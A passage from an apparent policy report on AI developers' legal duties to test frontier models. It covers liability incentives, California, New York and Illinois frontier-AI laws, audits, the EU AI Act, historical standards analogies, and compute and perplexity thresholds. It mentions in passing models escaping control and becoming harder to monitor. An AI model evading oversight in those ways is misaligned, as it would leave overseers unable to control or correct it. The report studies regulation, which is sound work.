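Neither rule works well for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety programmes. Since it cannot lose more than it owns, its expected payments under each programme are as follows.

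| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damages if liable | Total if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, a company that cared only about money would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. This supports Ramakrishnan's view that negligence can give better incentives when bankruptcy is possible. But Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected damage. If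 the court required that programme, the company would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Punitive damages would not change its choice, because it would have no money left to pay them.

### The legal risk of looking for danger

Both kinds of liability can discourage a company from studying its own product. A test that reveals a danger can help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury. It can also show that managers knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same incentive, but regulators can order some of them to test. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because the public depends on a few companies to discover what their models can do.

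A company that never looks for dangers can also lose a negligence case, since failing to investigate an obvious one is careless. This risk is serious when evaluators agree that a particular test is necessary. When they disagree, the company can argue that the test was unproven and that many competent people would have skipped it. Disagreement therefore makes it legally safer not to run the test, because a bad result would remove that excuse and leave a damaging document in the company's files.

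The way a company releases its model can have a similar effect. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company may be able to identify from its logs who used it for a cyberattack. If anyone can download the model, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Allowing downloads, the riskier choice, can thus be harder to sue over. Under negligence, the company at least risks a jury finding that choice careless.

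Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that injured someone and had either not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or not hired competent, independent people to look for such risks. This would make it more expensive for developers to remain ignorant of risks, although a court would still have to decide which evaluators were competent. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough and concludes that governments should require developers to investigate serious risks before anyone is hurt.

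## Meeting statutes that require best practice or the state of the art

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to assess serious risks. Most duties in the state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a set amount of training computation. All four laws refer to good professional practice, but none lists the tests developers should run. A developer's compliance officer has to turn this wording into a testing plan, and from 2028 an outside auditor will have to check whether the company followed it.

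### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, outside testing and cybersecurity. One of the ten is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

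The law doesn't specify whose agreement makes a consensus. "Industry" could mean only the few companies that train the leading models, or also include the evaluators who test them. On the narrow reading, a practice that every independent evaluator recommends but no developer follows would not count. "Approaches" is also vague. A company could describe its approach by writing that it found no consensus on how much elicitation is enough and therefore set its own rule.

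The California Legislature stated in the law's opening findings that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to create, use and publish safety frameworks. A compliance officer can infer from this that a company needs a framework, but not which tests belong in it. Another provision encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practices in their reports on new models. A developer's lawyer could argue that the legislature deliberately left the quality of those reports to the companies.

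SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than the term suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight". The self-harm tests in the Raine case therefore fall outside the required framework. The computer worm that wrecked several hospitals in the earlier example might also fall outside it, despite causing $10 billion of damage, because a criminal was directing the model.

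A careful compliance officer would begin with the practices that evaluators agree on. In the framework, the officer can commit the company to recording the model version, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success in every test report, and can cite the Singapore Consensus for that list. The officer can also cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that covers how an organisation should manage its AI work but not how to test whether a model helps people make pathogens. Where evaluators disagree, the officer should state what the company chose and why, without calling the choice an industry best practice.

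Using that label could violate another part of SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The prohibition exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exception among the changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exception matters most where experts disagree, since it probably protects a developer that honestly adopts one defensible reading of its results. The FTC's advertising rule is stricter, because an honest belief does not substitute for evidence the company should have had.

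### New York's stricter wording

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act copies most of SB 53, including the ten subjects, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them.

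A company that writes "we consider relevant best practices" has arguably described an approach but given no detail. "Handles" also suggests what the company actually does, while an "approach" could be an aspiration. A court might still see little difference between the two laws. A company that operates in both states can avoid the question by writing one framework detailed enough for New York.

New York's Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules, so the office could clarify what counts as an industry consensus or how much detail is enough. Earlier drafts of California's law let the attorney general make rules about its definitions, but the final version relies on recommendations to the legislature instead, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Those recommendations cover which models and companies the law applies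 to, but not the meaning of "best practices", so a California developer may have to wait for a court to interpret the phrase.

### Broken promises and weak ones

In California, New York and Illinois, only the state attorney general can sue for penalties over a framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest companies these duties cover have $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that.

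The New York and Illinois laws expressly give private individuals no right to sue. SB 53 expressly bars them only from seeking its civil penalties, which are reserved for the attorney general. A private plaintiff might therefore try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that other laws forbid, but it is unclear whether a court would allow this. In all three states, an injured person can still offer the framework as evidence in a negligence case.

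An attorney general will usually find it easier to prove that a developer broke a commitment in its framework than that the commitment was inadequate. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testers at least 15 working days with the final version of each model, but the company releases a model after giving them eight. The attorney general can prove the breach with the release date and the access logs. All three laws penalise a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so nobody has to testify that 15 days was the right period.

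Suppose a rival promises to test for three days and does so. To penalise it, the attorney general would have to argue that its framework did not meet the law's requirements, perhaps because it left out one of the ten subjects. That would be difficult if the framework covered all ten, even superficially. The attorney general could argue that the rival ignored an industry consensus, but would then have to prove that developers agreed on a minimum period. The company that tested for eight days could therefore pay a penalty while the rival that tested for three does not.

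A compliance officer can reduce the legal risk by making vaguer promises or by changing existing ones. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose a company shortens its testing period on 1 June, releases a model on 5 June and publishes the change on 28 June. It could argue that it complied with the framework in force on each date. The attorney general could answer that the old promise stayed on the website for almost four weeks and misled anyone who read it. The attorney general's argument seems stronger, but the company can avoid the dispute by publishing a change before relying on it.

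Evidence of a broken promise may come from the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they tell the attorney general about a suspected violation. It does not protect contractors, whom an earlier version covered, according to the California State Assembly. An outside tester who sees the company cut a test short therefore takes a greater risk by reporting it than a protected employee would.

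### The auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's wording for the framework and adds an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The framework and audit duties both begin in 2028. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

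The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

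Legislators tightened the rules on auditors after Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing would stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing the job, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans all contributed to the changes. Under the final text, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

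The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A small firm that earned most of its income from one developer would have a strong reason to please it. The ban on financial interests may not cover this, since the law expressly allows payment. The report must disclose any conflict of interest held by a member of the audit team.

### Compliance and validity

Commentators disagree about how much the auditor must examine. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes an auditor who checks whether the developer followed its own framework but does not judge the model's abilities or whether the safeguards are good enough.

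The law's text is closer to the second description, because it requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised while thinking that none measured anything useful. Four possible commitments show how the two jobs differ.

| Commitment in the framework | What an auditor can check | What evaluators may still dispute |
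|---|---|---|
| "We run our cyberattack tests on the final version before release." | Version records and test dates | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| "We delay release if the model completes more than 20% of the tasks." | Scores, marking and the release decision | Whether 20% is a sensible limit |
| "We make a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance." | Whether testers made and recorded some effort | How much effort is serious |
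| "We may consult outside experts." | Almost nothing, since the company can't break this promise | Whether outside experts were necessary |

Ordinary audit techniques work well for the first two. Suppose the company ran 40 tests in a year and departed from its own procedure in four of them. Without a theory of AI risk, an auditor can calculate that examining 10 tests chosen at random leaves about a 30% chance of missing all four departures, and that examining 20 reduces that chance to about 5%.

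But the audit still has to address validity to some extent, because the same section of the law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company tests a model on written questions about laboratory procedures, then reports that the model "cannot help a novice make a pathogen". To decide whether the company complied, the auditor must consider whether the test supports that claim. The good-faith exception makes this easier, since the auditor only has to decide whether the statement was honest and reasonable, but checking the test dates alone would not be enough.

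Auditors may also disagree with developers about access. The law gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary", but lets the developer ban copying or require them to read documents on its premises. It does not mention access to the model. An auditor who wants to repeat some of the tests should have the contract guarantee that access before accepting the job.

### The objection that no audit method exists

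Trade groups for technology companies questioned whether anyone could carry out the audits that Illinois SB 315 would require. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, written testimony to a House committee on behalf of NetChoice, Bos (2026) objected that the bill had no defined methodology, no standards for what audits should assess and no system for certifying auditors. Developers that failed to find these "non-existent auditors" would face penalties of up to $3 million. On 5 June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that Illinois should first study whether independent verification was feasible, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do.

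Bos also testified against a ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% chance would be reasonable. The version that the Senate had passed five days earlier contains no such ban, so an auditor in Illinois does not have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights calls the trade groups' argument weak because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and the audit is modest. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill. Their support is good evidence that they think they can comply, although large companies can also bear the cost more easily than smaller rivals.

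The objection is strongest where an auditor has to judge tests, because evaluators have no agreed method for the auditor to use. It is much weaker where the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants already has general standards for examining whether an organisation complied with specified requirements. Under those standards, the requirements must be clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions. A promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU researchers quote from a published framework, would be too vague. Developers are therefore partly responsible for the lack of a method, and they can correct some of it by writing more precise frameworks.

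### How accountants got their standards

Financial auditors once faced a similar demand. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in reported assets. Its president, a convicted swindler living under a false name, had created paperwork for warehouses of goods that did not exist. The auditors at Price Waterhouse examined the paperwork but did not visit the warehouses or write to the supposed customers. Most auditors at the time considered neither step necessary.

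The accountants' professional body changed its rules in 1939 so that auditors would normally observe the counting of stock and ask customers to confirm their debts. In 1941 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The profession had no general set of such standards until its members approved one in 1948.

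This history suggests that a legislature need not wait for standards before it requires audits. American accountants worked for about seven years under a phrase that nobody had fully defined, and the requirement gave them a reason to define it. But they were adding to an established practice, and the McKesson fraud had shown them which steps were missing. A financial auditor who doubts an inventory record can count the boxes in the warehouse. An AI auditor can repeat a test on the real model, which would expose invented results, but cannot count the attacks the model would make possible.

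Following the profession's standards does not always protect an auditor either. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), three auditors approved the accounts of Continental Vending, whose president had taken about $3.5 million from it through a related company. That company could not repay the money, and most of the security for the debt was Continental's own shares and bonds. The published accounts did not make this clear. Eight expert accountants testified that the auditors had met professional standards. The appeals court still upheld the auditors' criminal convictions. It held that compliance with the standards was persuasive evidence of good faith but not a complete defence, and that the jury could decide for itself whether the accounts as a whole gave a fair picture.

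*Simon* was a fraud case in which the prosecution had to prove dishonesty, so it does not make auditors liable for honest mistakes. It is still a useful warning for an AI auditor who finds that a company followed its framework but left an alarming result out of its public report. If the auditor truthfully listed the completed tests but did not mention that result, the list could mislead readers.

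### What Europe requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. A company that describes its approach honestly but tests badly could comply with California's law and still violate Article 55.

The European phrase's two requirements, standardisation and the state of the art, can conflict. By the time standards bodies agree on a protocol, evaluators may have found a better one. A benchmark on which every leading model scores close to 100% may be standardised, but it is hardly state of the art. A compliance officer may need to run both a familiar test, so that others can compare the results, and a newer one that is still difficult enough to be informative.

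European law normally resolves this kind of uncertainty with *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models.

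Work on other parts of the Act shows how long standards can take. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first would appear in about June 2030.

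Until then, companies can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament briefing notes that only the standards carry a presumption of conformity. Following the Code gives a company a good argument that it complied, but the Commission can still disagree. Companies that reject the Code must show that they used other adequate means.

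The Code also interprets the Act's term "state of the art" to mean the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Suppose all five leading developers use the same elicitation method, and researchers then publish a better one. A developer that kept the old method could tell California that it followed the industry consensus, but might fall short of the European standard. The Code does not specify how soon a developer must adopt a new method, or how many researchers must first confirm that it works.

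### Enforcement in Europe in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any American state can demand for a single violation.

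In 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the standards were late. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. The delay does not cover powerful general-purpose models, whose testing duties are already in force.

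By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

These requests suggest how enforcement may work while evaluators disagree. An official can compare a company's earlier risk assessment with what later happened, and ask why the tests missed it. That is easier than deciding in advance which test is the state of the art, but it requires an incident to have occurred and depends on what the company chooses to reveal. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and supporters including Stuart Russell warn that the Act's most demanding duties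 rest on companies' own declarations. They urge the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have begun to let outsiders check more of their work. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

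OpenAI followed in November with "Our first phase of embedded assessments", which describes agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because an examiner works for a public authority and has legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw, while METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. But the arrangement does address one weakness of an annual audit, which is that an auditor who arrives months after testing may find only the final report. Someone present during testing can see which results the company discarded and whether managers shortened the work.

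A compliance officer at a third company now has to decide whether embedded evaluators are an industry-consensus best practice. Two companies made such agreements within five weeks of each other, but on different terms, which is probably not a consensus. Still, the agreements make it harder to argue that such access is impossible, and a plaintiff in a negligence case could cite them as the barge owners cited the tugs that already had radios. If most leading developers make similar agreements, a company will need a better justification for a framework that relies entirely on internal testing.

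If an embedded evaluator such as METR helped to design a company's tests and then conducted the Illinois audit of whether the company had tested properly, it would be reviewing its own work. Illinois does not expressly prohibit this, but a cautious developer would use a separate auditor and let that auditor interview the embedded team.

### Federal guidance and federal preemption

SB 53 and its counterparts also refer to "national standards". The most likely source of these standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023 and a second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025. In January 2026 it issued a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results.

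It is debatable whether voluntary guidance, some of it in draft, counts as a national standard. A compliance officer takes little risk in treating it as one, because the state laws require the company only to describe how it incorporates such standards. The officer can list the NIST practices the company follows and explain why it rejects any others. The benchmark guidance will be most useful to an auditor, who can compare the company's records with a public document instead of relying on personal opinion.

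Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called *preemption*, so a new federal law could displace much of this state regulation. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

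Meanwhile, New York has opened registration for the developers its Act covers ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). The FTC's proposed theory of preemption concerns state laws that make companies alter truthful AI output, and a duty to publish a framework does not obviously do that. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. This may make it harder to pass a law that removes state rules without replacing them. A developer that stopped preparing for New York's January deadline in the hope of preemption would be taking an unnecessary risk.

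## How an early testing method becomes fixed in law

Phrases such as "best practices" are hard to enforce, but their meaning can change as evaluators learn more. An official who wants a rule that is easier to enforce can write a particular test into the law. Companies may then have to keep using that test long after evaluators have stopped trusting it.

Suppose a group of evaluators publishes a cyberattack test with 500 tasks in 2027. Two years later they replace it with a harder second edition, because developers have learned to train their models for the first one. Officials and companies could still keep the first edition in use in several ways.

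### How the old edition survives

An agency can make the test binding through *incorporation by reference*, citing an outside document in a rule instead of writing out its contents. US federal agencies generally have to cite a specific edition, because citing "the latest version" would let the private group that wrote the test change the law without public comment. When a new edition appears, companies therefore still have to pass the old edition's test until the agency amends its rule.

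A legislature can write a threshold into a statute, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20% of a test's tasks. Only the legislature can then change the threshold, and it may have hundreds of other bills to consider.

A *safe harbour* is a promise that a company will not be liable if it does a certain thing, such as passing the first edition. The company may also run the second edition, but it has little reason to, because a good result adds no protection and a plaintiff might show a bad one to a jury. A presumption of conformity, like the one EU law attaches to harmonised standards, has a similar but weaker effect, because the authorities can still try to prove that the company broke the law.

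Settlements can spread a test from one company to the next. When an agency such as the FTC settles a case, it usually issues a *consent order*, which binds the company for years. Lawyers tend to base each new order on the last one, so a test can be copied without a judge ever having examined it. Agencies may also prefer to name a specific test rather than require "adequate evaluation", because courts can refuse to enforce a vague order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court refused to enforce an order that told a medical laboratory to run a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do.

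Companies can keep an old test in use even when no law requires it. A developer that has built software, trained staff and collected years of results around the first edition loses much of that investment if a regulator switches to the second. It will probably argue for the old test, and officials may hear less from the people who would benefit from the new one. Judges can also keep an old test in use by following earlier rulings that accepted it, as they did with bite-mark evidence.

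An official can judge whether a test is likely to stay in law by comparing how easily it was adopted with how hard it would be to remove. American limits on chemicals in workplace air were far easier to adopt than to remove.

### Workplace air and the list of 1968

The 1970 law that created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and consensus standards without the usual notice and public comment. In 1971 OSHA used this shortcut to set exposure limits for more than 400 substances. Most came from a list that the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association, had published in 1968 and that the government already applied to its own contractors.

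The list reflected less scientific consensus than its adoption suggests. Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem reported in 1988 that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting the association's limits for about 100 substances. But the association at least revised its list every year, while OSHA's version stayed the same.

For example, OSHA's 1971 limit for n-hexane, a solvent that can damage the nerves, was 500 parts per million of air. The association later lowered its own recommendation to 50, so an employer could expose workers to almost ten times the recommended level without exceeding OSHA's limit.

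In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up by issuing a single rule that tightened 212 limits, including the one for n-hexane, and added 164 for substances that had none. The agency estimated that the changes would prevent almost 700 deaths a year. Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too weak.

In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule. The judges accepted that OSHA could regulate many substances at once but held that it had to justify each limit separately, by showing that workers faced a significant risk at the existing level, that the new limit would reduce the risk, and that the affected industries could meet it. The old limits then came back into force. The court had not found them safe, and OSHA had never had to prove they were, because it had adopted them through the shortcut.

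OSHA said in 2014 that it had exposure limits for fewer than 500 chemicals and that 95% of them had not changed since 1971. It has since replaced a few, including those for silica in 2016 and beryllium in 2017, but nearly all the others still bind employers. By 2014, it had set or updated limits for only about 30 substances through the ordinary procedure. At that pace, repeating the 212 revisions of 1989 would take about 300 years.

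The beryllium limit was even older than the 1968 list. Two health specialists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission settled on it in a taxi in the late 1940s. They started from the limits for heavy metals and adjusted for beryllium's much lighter atoms. This was a sensible guess given that they had almost no data, and the limit lasted nearly 70 years.

The fixed limits leave some room for stricter protection. California and several other states enforce stricter limits, and OSHA's website lists newer recommendations beside its own. In a 1987 case involving General Dynamics, an appeals court held that an employer who knows that a standard does not protect its workers may have to do more. But an inspector has to prove what the employer knew, which is much harder than measuring exposure.

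### The fuel-economy test of 1975

Congress deliberately wrote the test for car fuel economy into law. A 1975 statute required carmakers to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. It also required the Environmental Protection Agency to measure passenger cars with the procedures it had used for the 1975 model year, "or procedures that give comparable results".

Under those procedures, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory. For the city test, a driver follows a pattern of speeds based on a Los Angeles commute and never exceeds 57 miles per hour. The highway test averages 48 miles per hour and peaks at 60. The laboratory is at a mild temperature, and the air conditioning is off.

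Drivers soon found that they got fewer miles per gallon than the window stickers showed. Congress had not tied the stickers to the 1975 procedures in the same way, so the EPA could correct the stickers. Starting with 1985 models, it cut the city figure by 10% and the highway figure by 22%. For 2008 models, it introduced a method that also accounts for faster driving, cold weather and air conditioning.

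Suppose a car scores 30 mpg in the city test and 45 mpg in the highway test. The EPA combines these results into about 35 mpg for legal compliance, but its 2008 formula for the stickers shown to buyers turns them into about 27 mpg. The sticker figure is about a quarter lower than the compliance figure, and regulators usually put the average gap at 20% to 25%.

Congress had a good reason to fix the method in law, because the 27.5 mpg target made sense only with a particular test. If the EPA had switched the compliance test to something like the 2008 method, a car would have needed about 36 mpg on the old test to score 27.5 on the new one. Carmakers would have faced a much stricter requirement than the one Congress had passed.

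The same problem could arise with the cyberattack test. If a model completes 24% of the tasks in the first edition but only 12% in the harder second edition, a regulator who switches to the second edition but keeps the 20% limit has accidentally relaxed the rule.

Writing the test into law also changed which improvements carmakers had reason to make. A more efficient air conditioner saved fuel on the road but did not improve a score measured with the air conditioning off. Regulators eventually gave carmakers credits for such improvements, which partly corrected the incentive but made the rules more complicated. The old test remains the basis for compliance, although in 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing the standard to zero.

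### Counting training computation

Legislators have already fixed one measurement in AI law, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as the National Law Review explains. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is one of the most powerful if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

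Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a common type of model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below California's threshold. Training it on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is above it.

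The total measures how much work the computers did, not what the model learned. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), lawmakers used it because they largely assumed that developers would reach more advanced abilities by scaling up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A developer can also calculate the total before training starts, but nobody knows how well a model will do on a cyberattack test until the model exists.

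Computation can become a less reliable measure of capability in two ways. One is that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Its researchers had earlier estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one scale, finds even faster improvement, though broadly in line with earlier work. If the computation halves every eight months, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 will take an eighth of that in 2028. By 2029 a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the European threshold.

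Models also gain ability after pretraining. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this later work, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. California counts the computation a developer uses for later training, but not the computation a model uses to answer a customer. Two companies could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, though its training total would be the same for both.

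In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken less than the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The law firm Orrick had predicted in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that cheaper computing and heavy investment could instead bring more models over the threshold, and that may still happen.

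If Anthropic counted operations the way SB 53 does, most of those models are not "frontier models" under the law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company releases a frontier model, so Anthropic could release one of its best models without having to publish a report on it.

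The disclosure also shows how little outsiders know about the number they are arguing over. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said this was about 100 times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers. Anthropic's figures, published four days later, put most of its 2026 models at less than ten times the threshold. His concern about smaller companies is still reasonable, although a revenue test like California's would address much of it.

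California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

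Computation meets the first two criteria better than most tests of ability do. Outsiders cannot easily verify how much computation a company used, as Sacks's mistake, or at least imprecision, suggests, but an auditor could check the company's computing records. A department that follows the criteria may therefore recommend a different number but keep computation as the measure.

### The dispute over perplexity

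In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text.

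Perplexity is calculated from the probability a model gives to each token that actually comes next. If *p* is that probability, the model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over a large amount of text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If it improves to 50%, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit would forbid developers from going *below* a certain perplexity.

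OpenAI's chief scientist had made the technical case for perplexity eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers' many methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so perplexity tracks the source of progress. Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computation, because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, even though the number of operations does not rise. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone for this reason.

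Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Developers measure loss at the end of pretraining, so it does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

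Kaplan used OpenAI's published losses to show how much this leaves out. Faisal gives the figures and each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

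If companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic found the same pattern in three versions of its Claude Sonnet model, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Patel (2026), who studies how to forecast models' performance, also describes loss as only weakly tied to the abilities developers care about.

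A limit on loss could also give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Treating one stage of training as the dangerous one could therefore move the work into a stage that is harder to make safe.

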